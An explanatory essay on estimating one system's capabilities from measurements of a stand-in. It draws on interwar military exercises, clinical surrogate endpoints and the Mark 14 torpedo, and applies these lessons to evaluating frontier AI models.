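# Estimating a system's capabilities from a surrogate: when stand-ins for unfielded weapons and frontier AI models give valid results

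## What a surrogate estimate is and what makes it valid

A surrogate estimate is a statement about what one system can do, inferred from measurements of another. Before the Second World War, the German army used Panzer I chassis in place of tanks in experiments, as the cover photograph of a study from CNA, an American defence research organisation, shows. Officers could watch these stand-ins to judge what units with proper tanks might do. Similarly, a company may test an earlier version of an AI model for dangerous skills because the final version exists only shortly before release. The company then uses those results to judge the final version, which may have had more training.

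In both cases people measure a surrogate, which is a system, model, player or task that stands in for the one they care about. The target system is the one whose performance they want to know. If the question is how well a defence battery works, the battery is the target system, and a missile it shoots at in a trial is a test missile or target missile. A calibration pair is a case in which somebody has measured both the surrogate and the target system and can compare the results.

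Testers may use a substitute because the target system does not exist yet. For this reason, navies between the wars exercised with stand-in aircraft carriers, and AI developers forecast large models from small training runs. Testers may also be unable to obtain the system, as is usually the case with an enemy's missile, or the real test may be too dangerous to run.

### From a score to an estimate, and three ways to be wrong

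The tester first measures the surrogate, then applies a link, which is a rule for converting surrogate scores into scores for the target system. Ideally, the link is based on calibration pairs. The result is a statement about the target system with a margin of error. The measurement, the link and the result can each be wrong in different ways.

Sampling error comes from the measurement, since a surrogate that attempts 100 tasks would score slightly differently on another 100 of the same kind. Link error comes from fitting the link to only a few imperfectly measured calibration pairs, which makes the line a little too steep or too flat. Extrapolation error arises when the tester applies the link outside the range where it has been checked, and the link is different there.

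An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose that surrogates scored 20, 40 and 60, and their target systems later scored 10, 20 and 30. Each target system scored half as much as its surrogate, so if a new surrogate scores 90, the predicted score for its target system is 45.

The first source of error is sampling. If the score is the percentage of tasks passed, and the surrogate passed 90 of 100 independent tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 100, or 3 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval for the surrogate's score is about 84 to 96, and halving it gives a prediction between 42 and 48. With 10,000 tasks at the same pass rate, the interval for the prediction shrinks to between 44.7 and 45.3.

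To illustrate the link error, suppose a small slip in one old measurement had given the last of the three target systems a score of 33 instead of 30. The best-fitting straight line through the three pairs then predicts 21 instead of 20 for a surrogate score of 40, in the middle of the range. For a surrogate score of 90, well beyond the end of the range, the prediction rises by almost 5 points, to nearly 50. More calibration pairs would reduce this error, but more tests of the new surrogate would not.

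Now suppose that the three old pairs were exact, but that the slope doubles above a surrogate score of 60, so each further point on the surrogate corresponds to one point on the target system. The target's true score is then 30 + 30 = 60. The tester who ran 10,000 tasks has an interval from 44.7 to 45.3 and is wrong by 15 points. The tester can't discover this error by testing the surrogate more, because the surrogate really does score 90 and further tests only narrow the interval around 45.

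In symbols, let s be the surrogate's true score and ŝ its measured score. Let f be the link that holds in the checked range, f̂ the tester's fitted version of it, and t the true score of the target system. Then

f̂(ŝ) − t = [f̂(ŝ) − f̂(s)] + [f̂(s) − f(s)] + [f(s) − t].

The brackets hold the sampling error, the link error and the extrapolation error, in that order. In the example the first two are zero and the last is −15. (Real systems also scatter around any line, even inside the checked range, and this scatter falls into the last bracket too. But calibration pairs show how large it is, and a tester can put it into the margin of error.)

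A calibration pair from above 60 would expose the doubled slope. A single system with a surrogate score of 75 and a real score of 45, where the old link gives 37.5, would be enough to signal a problem. Without such a pair, the tester needs some understanding of why the link holds, and so of where it might stop holding. A back-test can also help. It compares an earlier estimate with what happened, or applies a method to old data to see whether it would have given the right answer. A back-test can show how well a method extrapolated in the past, but the next extrapolation may go further than any of those tested.

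### Kass's four requirements

Military experimenters treat surrogates as part of the larger problem of making an experiment valid. *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (Kass, 2008) sets out four requirements for a valid warfighting experiment. Kass, an analyst who supported the US Army's Operational Test Command, adapted older work by social scientists on experiments outside the laboratory. His running example is a two-day exercise in which troops look for targets with their current sensors on the first day and with new ones on the second. The measure is the percentage of targets they detect.

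The troops must be able to use the new capability. If the new sensors break down, or the operators have had too little training, a poor result on the second day is no evidence about the sensors. Kass regards this as the most common failure, and writes that the main lesson from most experiments is that the new capability was not ready. The experimenters must also be able to detect an effect above the noise, which is easier with more trials, better instruments and steadier conditions. They must then be able to isolate its cause. Operators who practised on the first day may find more targets on the second whichever sensors they use, so the experimenters have to vary the order or add a comparison group. Finally, the result must relate to real operations, with real units and an enemy who reacts.

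Kass lists the representativeness of surrogate systems under the last of these requirements, which is where the main threat to validity lies. An exercise with a stand-in sensor can meet the other three requirements and still mislead if the stand-in sees further than the real sensor will, or never jams. In a later set of slides, *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity*, Kass (2009) sorts 21 threats to validity by requirement. One is that the functions of the tested item do not represent the future capability. He advises making sure that the surrogate has those functions, which is sound but requires someone to know what the future capability will do. Another threat is that the players, who are also surrogates, do not represent the real unit, either because they lack training or because they are a "golden crew" with too much of it.

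A stand-in can also fail the requirement that troops be able to use the capability. If it lacks a function that the real system will have, or has it only nominally, the troops cannot use that function and the experiment shows no benefit from it. An improvised stand-in may also change between trials as engineers repair it, and Kass counts such changes among the threats to isolating a cause.

Yet a surrogate can make the two middle requirements easier to meet, which is a large part of its appeal. In a computer simulation, experimenters can easily reduce sampling error by repeating the same battle under identical conditions, and they can change one thing at a time to see its effect. The simulation's link to the real system remains in doubt, however. Field exercises with real equipment come much closer to operations, but they seldom include enough repetitions to show what caused a result. Kass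 concludes that no experiment can fully satisfy all four requirements, because meeting one makes the others harder to meet.

To get around this, he proposes a sequence he calls model-exercise-model. Experimenters simulate many variants of a battle, play the most promising one in a live exercise, adjust the simulation until it matches what the troops did, and then rerun the variants. The live exercise amounts to a single calibration pair, and the results for variants that nobody played are still extrapolations. Kass claims only that the adjustment adds credibility to the simulation, and he gives no figures on how often adjusted simulations turn out right.

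### Why correlation is not enough

Medicine has the most exact discussion of when a substitute measurement is acceptable. Trials that wait for patients to die or recover are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint, in place of the outcome that matters to the patient, called the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a surrogate should meet a much stricter standard than correlating well with the true endpoint.

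By his definition, a measurement is a surrogate endpoint only if a valid test of "these treatments do not differ on the surrogate" is also a valid test of "these treatments do not differ on the true endpoint". He turned this into a condition that researchers can check against data. Write λ for the death rate at time t, S for the patient's record on the surrogate up to that time, and x for the treatment. The condition is

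λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S).

The condition means that among patients with the same record on the surrogate, the death rate is the same whichever treatment they had. The treatment can therefore affect survival only through the surrogate. Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the death rate, since otherwise it would be useless. Correlation shows only that this second requirement is met. A measurement is a surrogate only for particular treatments, because the first condition can fail for a new drug that works differently.

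The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what happens when the condition fails. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that this kind of irregularity is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, although no trial had yet shown that they saved lives. Eventually more than 200,000 people a year took them in the United States.

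The trial tested the assumption. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and continued with the 1,727 in whom one of them suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to that drug or a placebo, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate in every patient they compared. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. *Final report CAST study*, a summary in Journal Watch (1991), gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebos (3.5 percent).

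Extra beats did correlate with death, so doctors could use them to tell which patients were in greater danger, but not to predict what would happen when a drug removed the beats. If survival had depended on the beats alone, the treated patients should have done better. Fleming and DeMets list several ways a surrogate can fail. In the one they consider most important, the treatment also affects the outcome through an unintended route that bypasses the surrogate. They concede that such explanations are speculation for any particular drug.

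*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true endpoint within each group and still mislead about the direction of a treatment's effect. For example, suppose the true endpoint always equals the surrogate in the control group and is always twice the surrogate in the treated group. If treatment lowers the average surrogate value from 10 to 8, the average true value rises from 10 to 16. The surrogate would give the right conclusion if the same line related it to the true endpoint in both groups, which is Prentice's condition, or if researchers could predict each group's line accurately from earlier studies. Baker and Kramer think the second case is rare. Limited data cause sampling error in the estimated lines, and each earlier study probably also had a different line because it tested a different treatment.

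For weapons and AI models, the condition would be that once the surrogate's score is known, also knowing which system it stands for would not improve the estimate of that system's capability. A new design or training method corresponds to a new drug. Medical researchers can wait and record the true endpoint in the same patients, but testers of an unbuilt system can check the link between surrogate and capability only on older systems. The check is hard even in medicine, where Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) report that Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify and that his working condition matches his definition exactly only when the endpoints have two possible values, such as dead or alive.

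### Weaker claims that ask less of the link

So far the estimate has been a single number, 45, which statisticians call a point estimate. It depends on the whole link being right, including the slope. Often a decision needs only a lower bound, which states that the target system can do at least a given amount, or an upper bound, which states that it can do no more than a given amount.

In the invented example, suppose the tester assumes only that a higher surrogate score never goes with a lower real score. The new surrogate scored 90. The best earlier surrogate scored 60 and its target system scored 30, so the new target system should score at least 30. This lower bound still holds if the slope doubles and the true score is 60, but it is much less informative than an estimate of 45, and the only upper bound is the maximum of the scale.

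Which bound matters depends on the decision. A general who wants to rely on a weapon needs a lower bound on its performance, while someone judging whether a system is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound. A surrogate supports an upper bound only if it is at least as capable as the target system in every relevant respect, or if the test favours success. Kass relies on the second condition when he advises experimenters to choose the scenario that gives a new capability its best chance, because a capability that fails there would most likely fail elsewhere.

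A ranking is similarly a weaker claim than a level. Suppose two surrogates score 70 and 90. The old link predicts scores of 35 and 45 for their target systems, but with the doubled slope the true scores are 40 and 60. Both predicted levels are wrong, and the gap between the systems is twice what the tester expected, but the order is right. A buyer choosing between two designs may need only the order, but it is of little use to someone who has to know whether either system passes 50.

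Prentice made a similar choice when he required only a qualitative link between surrogate and true endpoint, arguing that researchers could apply it much more readily than a quantitative one. But a ranking is reliable only if the true outcome rises with the surrogate in the same way for both systems. This condition failed in the arrhythmia trial, and the ranking was reversed. The drugs reduced extra heartbeats more than placebo did, but patients taking them had worse survival.

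### Terms for AI models

The same questions arise with AI models. A model here is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. The developer sets these numbers by training rather than by hand. In training, a computer processes large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the numbers step by step. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, a rough measure of the size of the effort. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at a particular point in training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time.

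Evaluators commonly score models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. The score depends on the model and on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing time and extra training that evaluators use to bring out what the model can do. A model that solves 40 percent of the tasks when it has to answer at once might solve 60 percent when it can run programs and try again. A score from weak elicitation is therefore best read as a lower bound on the model's capability. If users will elicit the target system differently from how evaluators elicit the surrogate, the link between the two has to account for the difference in elicitation as well as the difference between the models.

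Some questions are about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with ordinary reference works, and 40 of another 100 complete it with those works and the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. When the task of concern is too dangerous to set, or still too hard for any model, evaluators may use a precursor test, which measures an easier or component skill and is meant to give warning before the dangerous skill appears. Here the task is the surrogate, and evaluators use performance on one skill to estimate another.

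A reference model is a model whose existing assessment a developer relies on for another model. Developers usually argue that the new model is no more capable than the reference model, so a finding of low risk for the reference model also holds for the new one. This argument uses a ranking as an upper bound, which is valid only if the two models rank in the same order on the dangerous skill as on whatever the developer measured.

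## Dummy tanks and stand-in aircraft carriers between the world wars

Armies and navies often used stand-ins in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Second World War later showed how the real equipment performed. The period therefore allows an unusually direct comparison between surrogates and target systems. *Wotan's Workshop* (McCue, 2005) makes this comparison for about ten experiments, most of them American or German.

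The officers who ran these experiments mainly wanted to learn how to use new weapons: who should command them, how orders should reach them and what other forces should go with them. Sometimes they also wanted to know how well the weapons would perform, such as how many shells would hit or how many bombs it would take to sink a ship. Stand-ins helped far more with learning how to use weapons than with predicting their performance, because learning to use a weapon depends largely on people and procedures, which were usually real.

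### German tanks of wood and canvas

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade it to have tanks. General Hans von Seeckt, who rebuilt the army, wanted a small, mobile force that included tanks. Under him the army built dummy tanks of wood and canvas on top of cars, or even bicycles, and used them in manoeuvres against opposing troops. A central problem was how to communicate with tanks that moved fast and scouted ahead, and in 1928 all the army's divisions took part in a communications exercise. In 1931 six exercises combined infantry with dummy tanks, and the results helped the army write requirements for the real tanks it was designing. After large manoeuvres in the autumn of 1935, the army decided to form three armoured divisions.

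A commander of canvas tanks has many of the same problems as a commander of real ones. He has to know where his vehicles are, get orders to them before the situation changes, and keep the infantry from falling behind. But a car under canvas has no armour, gun or tank engine, so exercises with it cannot show how many hits a tank survives, how often its gunner hits a target, or how many tanks break down on a long march. The Panzer I chassis that the army also used were better stand-ins for movement because they had tracks, though they broke down at the rate of a light vehicle, which is weak evidence about the heavier tanks that followed.

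The cars and bicycles often got stuck when they left the road. The experimenters began building better dummies rather than concluding that tanks were unsuited to mobile warfare. McCue praises them for remembering that the surrogates were tools of the experiment, not its subject. They had good reason to discount this failure, because the cars were clearly at fault and tanks had crossed broken ground in the First World War. Without such outside evidence, the same reasoning would be dangerous, because an enthusiast could blame the stand-in for every bad result.

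Where the equipment lacked a function, an umpire had to supply it. To imitate air reconnaissance, an officer, often a former airman, rode a motorcycle through the opposing lines, where the troops left him alone. He then wrote a report, and an umpire passed on to the commander only what an airman could have seen. The commander practiced using air reports, but their content depended on the umpire's assumption about how much an airman sees.

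The US Army's 1941 manoeuvres in Louisiana and the Carolinas show how much such assumptions can affect a result. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers took part, partly to test whether a small armoured force could beat a larger traditional one. The rules treated the .50 calibre machine gun as an anti-tank weapon, although it could no longer pierce tank armour, and in the Carolinas a small bag of flour counted as a grenade that could destroy a tank. The traditional force won. McCue attributes this partly to the rules, and partly to cheating, bold play by the winners and piecemeal attacks by the tanks. The result is a poor measure of how tanks perform against anti-tank weapons. But the army also learned that tanks need infantry with them, as nearly every country in the war eventually concluded.

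### From one seaplane to seventy planes

The US Navy's first aircraft carrier, *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that entered service in 1922. It was not available for the first four Fleet Problems, a series of 21 large exercises held between 1923 and 1940, so the navy used what StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of the exercises calls "constructive forces", in which one ship represented several.

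Fleet Problem I, in February 1923, tested the defences of the Panama Canal against air attack. The defending Blue side had 18 patrol planes. The attacking Black side had no carriers, so the organisers designated two battleships, *New York* and *Oklahoma*, as carriers. According to HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation*, *Oklahoma* catapulted a seaplane on 21 February to scout ahead of the fleet. Early the next morning a single plane, counted under the rules as a whole air group, took off from a group of small islands and flew in undetected. It dropped ten miniature bombs on the Gatun spillway without meeting fighters or anti-aircraft fire. The umpires ruled the spillway destroyed. Its loss would have lowered Gatun Lake until no ship could pass through the canal.

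McCue points out that one plane is harder to notice than the formation it stands for. Suppose the defenders have a 10 percent chance of spotting any one plane. If 15 planes came in separately, the chance of spotting at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent. Planes flying together do not give the defenders 15 separate chances, so the true figure lies between 10 and 79 percent, and one plane's flight is not enough to determine it. The damage was also decided by a ruling rather than measured. The exercise showed that an air attack on the canal was worth worrying about, but gave no usable estimate of its chance of success.

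Six years later the navy could repeat the attack with real carriers. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each carried more than 80 aircraft and could make 33 knots. They first took part in Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, on opposite sides. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the Black commander planned to take *Saratoga* and his battleships on a detour towards the Galápagos and approach the canal from an unexpected direction. The navy could not afford enough fuel for all the destroyers to go too, so Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves proposed sending *Saratoga* with only a cruiser.

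On 25 January *Lexington*, on the Blue side, launched planes because of a false report while Black battleships lay hidden in a squall 15 miles away. The battleships came out and opened fire on her. The umpires should have ruled her sunk, but they wanted to keep her in the exercise, so they ruled her damaged and limited her to 18 knots. At 5.48 the next morning *Saratoga* began launching 70 planes from about 140 miles away. They reached the canal at about seven and took the defenders completely by surprise, and the umpires judged two sets of locks destroyed. Blue battleships then found *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" her, and soon afterwards a submarine "sank" her again. McCue counts a third sinking, by aircraft from *Lexington*, and the umpires let her continue each time.

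Because the ships were real, the crews had to launch 70 planes around dawn and get them to a distant target, which the umpires would otherwise have had to assume they could do. Several pilots ran so low on fuel that they had to land and "surrender". The umpires still decided what bombs did to locks and what shells did to carriers. *Langley* had broken down, so the tender *Aroostook* took her place with one seaplane. Its pilot flew to the Atlantic end of the canal, but nobody had told the defenders there that he represented all of *Langley*'s aircraft, and they took little notice of him until he landed and explained.

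Officers learned a good deal from the exercise about how to use carriers. *Saratoga*'s dash, made partly because fuel was short, was an early trial of a fast carrier operating away from the battleships, which became a central idea of the Pacific war. The exercise did not settle whether the dash was too risky. The fleet's commander worried about the danger to the carriers, while the Black commander thought closing the canal was worth the loss of one.

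### Hit rates at the Naval War College

The umpires based their rules on those of the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers fought imaginary wars, above all against Japan, on charts and a large game board. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017) reconstructs these games from the college's files. In the tactical games, one move normally covered three minutes. Players wrote their orders, and screens kept them from seeing ships that would have been out of sight at sea. The staff measured a ship's life in hits by 14-inch shells and rounded damage down to a multiple of 10 percent. If a ship had a life of 20 hits, five hits meant 25 percent damage, which counted as 20 percent. Damage took effect only at the end of a move, so two ships could sink each other in the same move.

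For heavy guns, the staff knew how often crews hit in peacetime practice and how often they had hit in the First World War. These hit rates served as calibration pairs that let the staff estimate how much worse shooting becomes in battle.

The staff had almost no such data for aircraft. They could say roughly what a 1,000-pound bomb would do to a ship, but not how likely it was to hit one that was moving and turning. They tried to estimate air combat losses from gun-camera film of practice dogfights, which both they and their critics in the fleet knew was inadequate. In several games, slow scout planes from battleships and cruisers wrecked the flight decks of carriers that had fighters to defend them, a result that looks absurd today. The staff had also deliberately relaxed some of the limits of existing aircraft to explore what aircraft might do a few years later. Working pilots found the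 results unrealistic, but Friedman thinks that relaxing the limits was mostly an advantage while aircraft were improving so fast.

The college revised its rules each year, partly in response to the Fleet Problems, but the umpires in those exercises used rules from the college. If a game and an exercise agreed that a certain number of bombs would disable a carrier, both could be relying on the same guess, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The exercises could correct the rules on range, launching and navigation, because crews tested these in practice.

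Players in the war games had found that both sides would lose aircraft at a tremendous rate and that bombs would often put flight decks out of action. The navy therefore planned to train large numbers of pilots and wanted flight decks that crews could repair quickly. The carrier battles of 1942 broadly confirmed the players' findings. The Japanese carrier *Shōkaku*, for example, was damaged in the Coral Sea in May and missed the Battle of Midway a month later. Friedman argues that without decks that could be repaired quickly, the United States would at times have had no working carrier in the Pacific in 1942 and 1943.

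Individual weapons were much harder to predict. At Midway, American dive bombers wrecked four Japanese carriers in a day, while the torpedo squadrons from the American carriers lost most of their planes without scoring a hit. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* summarises the familiar account, in which the attackers caught the carriers while crews were refuelling and rearming aircraft. So much depended on timing that even this battle gives only a rough idea of a bomber's normal hit rate.

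### Nimitz and the surprises of the war

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet during the war, told students at the college in 1960 that officers had played the war with Japan so many times, and in so many ways, "that nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". An essay from the Hoover Institution quotes the remark and calls it part of a myth about the games. RockyMountainNavy's *Wargame History* (2019) gives a version from Friedman's book in which Nimitz made an exception for Japan's kamikaze pilots, who deliberately crashed their planes into ships.

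The remark has a solid basis. Players learned that the fleet could not sail straight across the Pacific to the Philippines, because it would lose too much on the way and have nowhere to repair its ships. It would have to capture island bases as it went. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman says that comments on the college's big game of 1933 led the head of the navy to revise the war plan into the one the fleet carried out from 1943 to 1945. Players on the Japanese side also made risky night torpedo attacks, because they found that their position called for them.

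But the games missed more than Nimitz acknowledged. They included no large submarine campaign against Japanese trade and very little fighting alongside allies. They didn't show what would make Japan surrender, and nobody foresaw the bloodshed on Okinawa. Most importantly, the players on the Japanese side were themselves surrogates, Americans who had Japanese ships and bases but thought like American officers.

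American planners had concluded from the games that a navy at war needs a steady supply of new pilots, and they wrongly assumed that the Japanese had too. Japan trained only small numbers until 1944. The Americans shot down most of a Japanese strike force in the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, but many officers condemned Admiral Raymond Spruance for letting the carriers escape. Nimitz then told Admiral William Halsey to make the carriers his main target in the next operation. At Leyte Gulf that autumn, the Japanese used the carriers, which had hardly any effective pilots left, as bait. Halsey chased them, and a powerful Japanese surface force reached the invasion area. Friedman traces both the misjudgement about the carriers and the surprise of the kamikaze to the mistaken assumption about pilots. He adds that including suicide attacks in the games might have made little difference,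 because the staff could not estimate how well ships would defend themselves against any mass air attack.

A game that resembled a later event did not necessarily predict it. In one game, a player sent a carrier to make a surprise raid on Tokyo, and American bombers from a carrier did raid Tokyo in April 1942. But with many games over 20 years, some were bound to resemble real events. Preparing officers for many possibilities is valuable, but a forecast also has to indicate which ones are likely. The Hoover essay on Nimitz's remark attributes the games' influence to teaching rather than prediction.

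### Why crude experiments gave good lessons

McCue finds it puzzling that so many of these experiments succeeded, because a model that gets important facts wrong should give worthless results. Officers worked out much of carrier warfare, for example, in exercises whose organisers barely knew what bombs do to ships.

He finds that nearly all the successful experiments dealt with large questions about major changes in warfare, and many were about command and communication. Their organisers set out to test an idea or a plan, not just to see what would happen, even if they later discovered something else. Good experimenters also kept to the rules, because they could interpret an outcome reached under crude rules but not one reached by cheating.

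McCue resolves the puzzle by arguing that the answer to a large question is often the same whichever details the experimenter gets wrong. His main example is the lesson that the attacker has the advantage in carrier warfare. Suppose that two carriers have 40 bombers each and that three hits disable a flight deck. If 10 percent of the bombers hit, the side that strikes first scores four hits on average and stops the other from launching. If 20 percent hit, it scores eight. The advice to strike first is the same in both cases, and on average it remains sound at any hit rate of at least 7.5 percent. But the average number of bombers needed to disable a carrier is 30 in the first case and 15 in the second.

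This explanation works as long as the true value lies in the range where the answer stays the same. Experimenters can look for that range by changing their assumptions and repeating the game. McCue does not show that the organisers of the Fleet Problems did this. He judges that their lessons would hold for a wide range of technologies, but he made that judgement knowing how the war went.

His examples also show that a stand-in need not look realistic. At about the time the United States entered the war, a navy school began training fighter directors, who guide fighters towards incoming bombers by radio. One foot on the floor of a hangar represented one nautical mile. Men on tricycles played the aircraft, under hoods that let them see only a few feet, and used a table to look up how fast to pedal. A plane at 180 knots covers three nautical miles a minute, so its tricycle had to cover three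 feet a minute. Trainees watched from a catwalk, as if looking at a radar screen. The timing was right because speed and distance were in the correct proportion, and the trainees found useful improvements on British practice, such as meeting raids at a different distance.

General William Mitchell's bombing of the former German battleship *Ostfriesland* in 1921 looked far more realistic because it used real aircraft, real bombs and a real ship. She sank, and Mitchell declared battleships obsolete. But she was easier to hit because she was stationary. She also had no crew to stop the leaks, and the bombing took two days, so she took on water overnight. In the Second World War, aircraft did sink many ships, but not by flying level over them and dropping heavy bombs, as Mitchell's pilots had. McCue counts the experiment as a failure and blames its dependence on details. Yet McCue (2003), in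 *The Practice of Military Experimentation*, lists the obsolescence of the battleship among the war's surprises. Mitchell was wrong about how aircraft would sink ships, but his larger claim held up rather well. This mixed result fits McCue's explanation better than a plain failure would.

### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

McCue's study cannot show how often experiments with surrogates succeed. He chose his cases to be instructive, and he knew how the war had ended. People remember the officers who foresaw carrier warfare, but there may be no record of a dull exercise that reached a wrong conclusion. Even for the Fleet Problems, much of the documentation is missing.

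McCue's account includes failures, one of which he seems to overlook when he writes that only Mitchell's results failed to hold up in the war. German engineers calculated that each shot from an anti-aircraft gun had a 25 percent chance of hitting an aircraft, and a proving-ground test gave the same figure. In the war the chance was about one in 4,000, a thousand times smaller. The test used a real gun, but hand-picked men stood in for ordinary crews, much like the "golden crew" that Kass warns about. The shells had specially made fuses that factories could not mass-produce to the same quality. Only one aircraft appeared at a time, always at a height that suited the gun, while Allied bombers later flew twice as high. McCue takes the story from the strategist Herman Kahn without giving a page reference, so the exact figures deserve some caution. An error anywhere near a thousandfold would overturn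 even the advice to strike first in the example of the two carriers.

One numerical estimate did come close to wartime results. Before the war, Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, wanted to attack convoys with groups of them. Some historians think the navy had earlier practised these tactics with torpedo boats. Torpedo boats cannot dive, but that would matter little because the submarines were to approach on the surface. From a war game in the winter of 1938–39, Dönitz concluded that he needed at least 300 submarines, and he separately estimated that they would have to sink about 667,000 tons of shipping a month. McCue checks this against the first years of the war, when slightly fewer than 60 submarines sank about 167,000 tons a month. At that rate, sinking 667,000 tons a month would have taken about 240 submarines. The check covers only the period before the United States entered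 the war, and it assumes that four times as many submarines would sink four times as much.

The record on numbers is mixed partly because numbers are easy to check. If a prediction says 25 percent of shots will hit and almost none do, it is plainly wrong. A lesson such as "carriers should strike first" fits many different battles, so it is much easier to count as a success afterwards. Stand-ins are therefore probably better for learning how to use a weapon than for predicting numbers, since the people and procedures were real, but by less than a list of famous successes suggests.

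## Test firings that did not predict combat: the Mark 14 torpedo and the Patriot missile

The German proving-ground test of anti-aircraft fire used a real gun and still predicted far too many hits. Even when a test uses the real weapon, some other part of it is nearly always a stand-in. Before the Second World War, the US Navy tested its Mark 14 torpedo with a harmless practice head instead of the explosive one. The US Army tested its Patriot missile in the late 1980s with a real interceptor, but the missiles it shot at were not the ones that Iraq fired in 1991.

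Combat eventually proved that the torpedo had faults. But analysts were still arguing years later about how many Iraqi missiles Patriot had destroyed, so it is hard to say how wrong its tests were.

### A practice torpedo that hid three faults

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered World War II. According to the Naval Submarine League, its Mark 6 exploder, the device that set off the charge, could respond either to a ship's magnetic signature as the torpedo passed under the keel or to a direct hit on the hull. Both methods used the same firing pin.

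According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*, the US Navy never ran the obvious test of firing production torpedoes at an old ship before the war. A torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money, the budget was small, and industry could not make nearly as many as the navy needed. All the American tests used exercise heads, in which an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor. The camera's pictures could confirm that a torpedo had passed under the ship, but not that the sensor would have worked. The Japanese navy, by contrast, carried out extensive live firings against target ships.

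The sensor did get some testing. A recollection published by the Destroyer History Foundation describes how staff checked new torpedoes by firing them from a barge in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island. The exercise head matched the warhead's shape and size but held water, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float and a boat could recover it. The staff also checked that the magnetic exploder reacted as it passed a simulated steel hull. This check tested one component, without a real ship or an explosive charge.

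The water in the test head may also have affected the torpedo's depth. Water weighs less than the same volume of explosive, so a water-filled head is lighter than the warhead unless it carries added weight. A torpedo that runs at ten feet with a light head will run deeper with a heavy one. According to the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare, tests at the navy's torpedo station in Newport in February and March 1942 found a depth error of four feet in the Mark 14. The station and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's weapons, blamed test heads that were lighter than the warhead.

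The real error was more than twice as large, and the range had little means of detecting it because the depth recorder travelled inside the exercise head. Both the torpedo and the recorder sense depth from water pressure. If something makes both read 10 feet too shallow, a torpedo set for 10 feet runs at 20 feet while the recorder shows 10. More firings with the same heads and recorders would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer, as with any error in the link.

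In June 1942, submariners in Australia measured how deep the torpedo ran without relying on any instrument inside it. They hung a large fishnet across the bay at Albany, and the submarine USS *Skipjack* fired at it from 850 yards, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* reports that two torpedoes set to run at ten feet went through the net at 25 and 18 feet, and one set to zero went through at 11 feet. The torpedoes therefore ran 15, 8 and 11 feet too deep, an average of just over 11 feet.

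The Bureau rejected the result because of the torpedoes' trim, or balance in the water. The objection was reasonable in principle, since a badly balanced torpedo is a poor stand-in for a live one. But the crew had prepared the torpedoes to weigh the same as live ones, while the Bureau's own test heads were too light. Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines, had the exercise head modified to meet the objection and got the same result. The head of the navy then ordered the Bureau to run its own test, and in August 1942 the Bureau announced that Mark 14s ran an average of ten feet too deep. Invention & Technology lists poorly designed tests, faulty record-keeping and badly calibrated equipment among the reasons. If Newport was right about the light heads, they explained less than half of the error.

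Fixing the depth fault did not make the torpedo reliable, because the three faults had hidden one another. According to the Naval Submarine League, the faulty magnetic trigger masked both the deep running and the failure to explode on impact. With a working magnetic trigger, a torpedo could run somewhat too deep and still explode under the ship. When nothing exploded, the captain could not tell whether the depth or the trigger was at fault. Torpedoes that passed under the ship also left the impact mechanism untested.

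An attack by USS *Tinosa* in 1943 tested that mechanism thoroughly. According to Mac, who writes a naval history blog, the submarine's captain, Daspit, fired four torpedoes at a ship and thought that two had hit, without visible damage. Two more hit and stopped the ship but did not sink her. He then fired nine from close range at right angles to the hull. All nine hit but none exploded, and Daspit took his last torpedo home. Even if only half of all exploders worked, nine duds in a row would happen once in 512 attempts. The target was stationary and the angle favourable, so poor aim could hardly explain the result. Tests then found a defect in the firing pistol, which should set off the charge on impact, and the navy corrected it. Mac writes that the navy had taken almost two years to react to the torpedo's problems.

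The earlier tests partly caused the delay. Naval History and Heritage Command writes that the Bureau first blamed the submarine captains, arguing that the torpedoes had worked well before the war. Unlike the German officers with their dummy tanks, the Bureau trusted its stand-in over reports from the only people who had fired the real weapon at ships.

### Test missiles and Iraqi Scuds

Patriot began as a defence against aircraft. A radar on the ground tracks both the target and the interceptor while a computer steers the interceptor, and a small radar on board detonates the warhead when the target is close. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes a warhead with about 900 metal pellets of 50 grams each, or 45 kilograms in total. In the late 1980s the Army changed the software so Patriot could also engage short-range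 ballistic missiles. A second upgrade, PAC-2, added a new fuse and heavier pellets.

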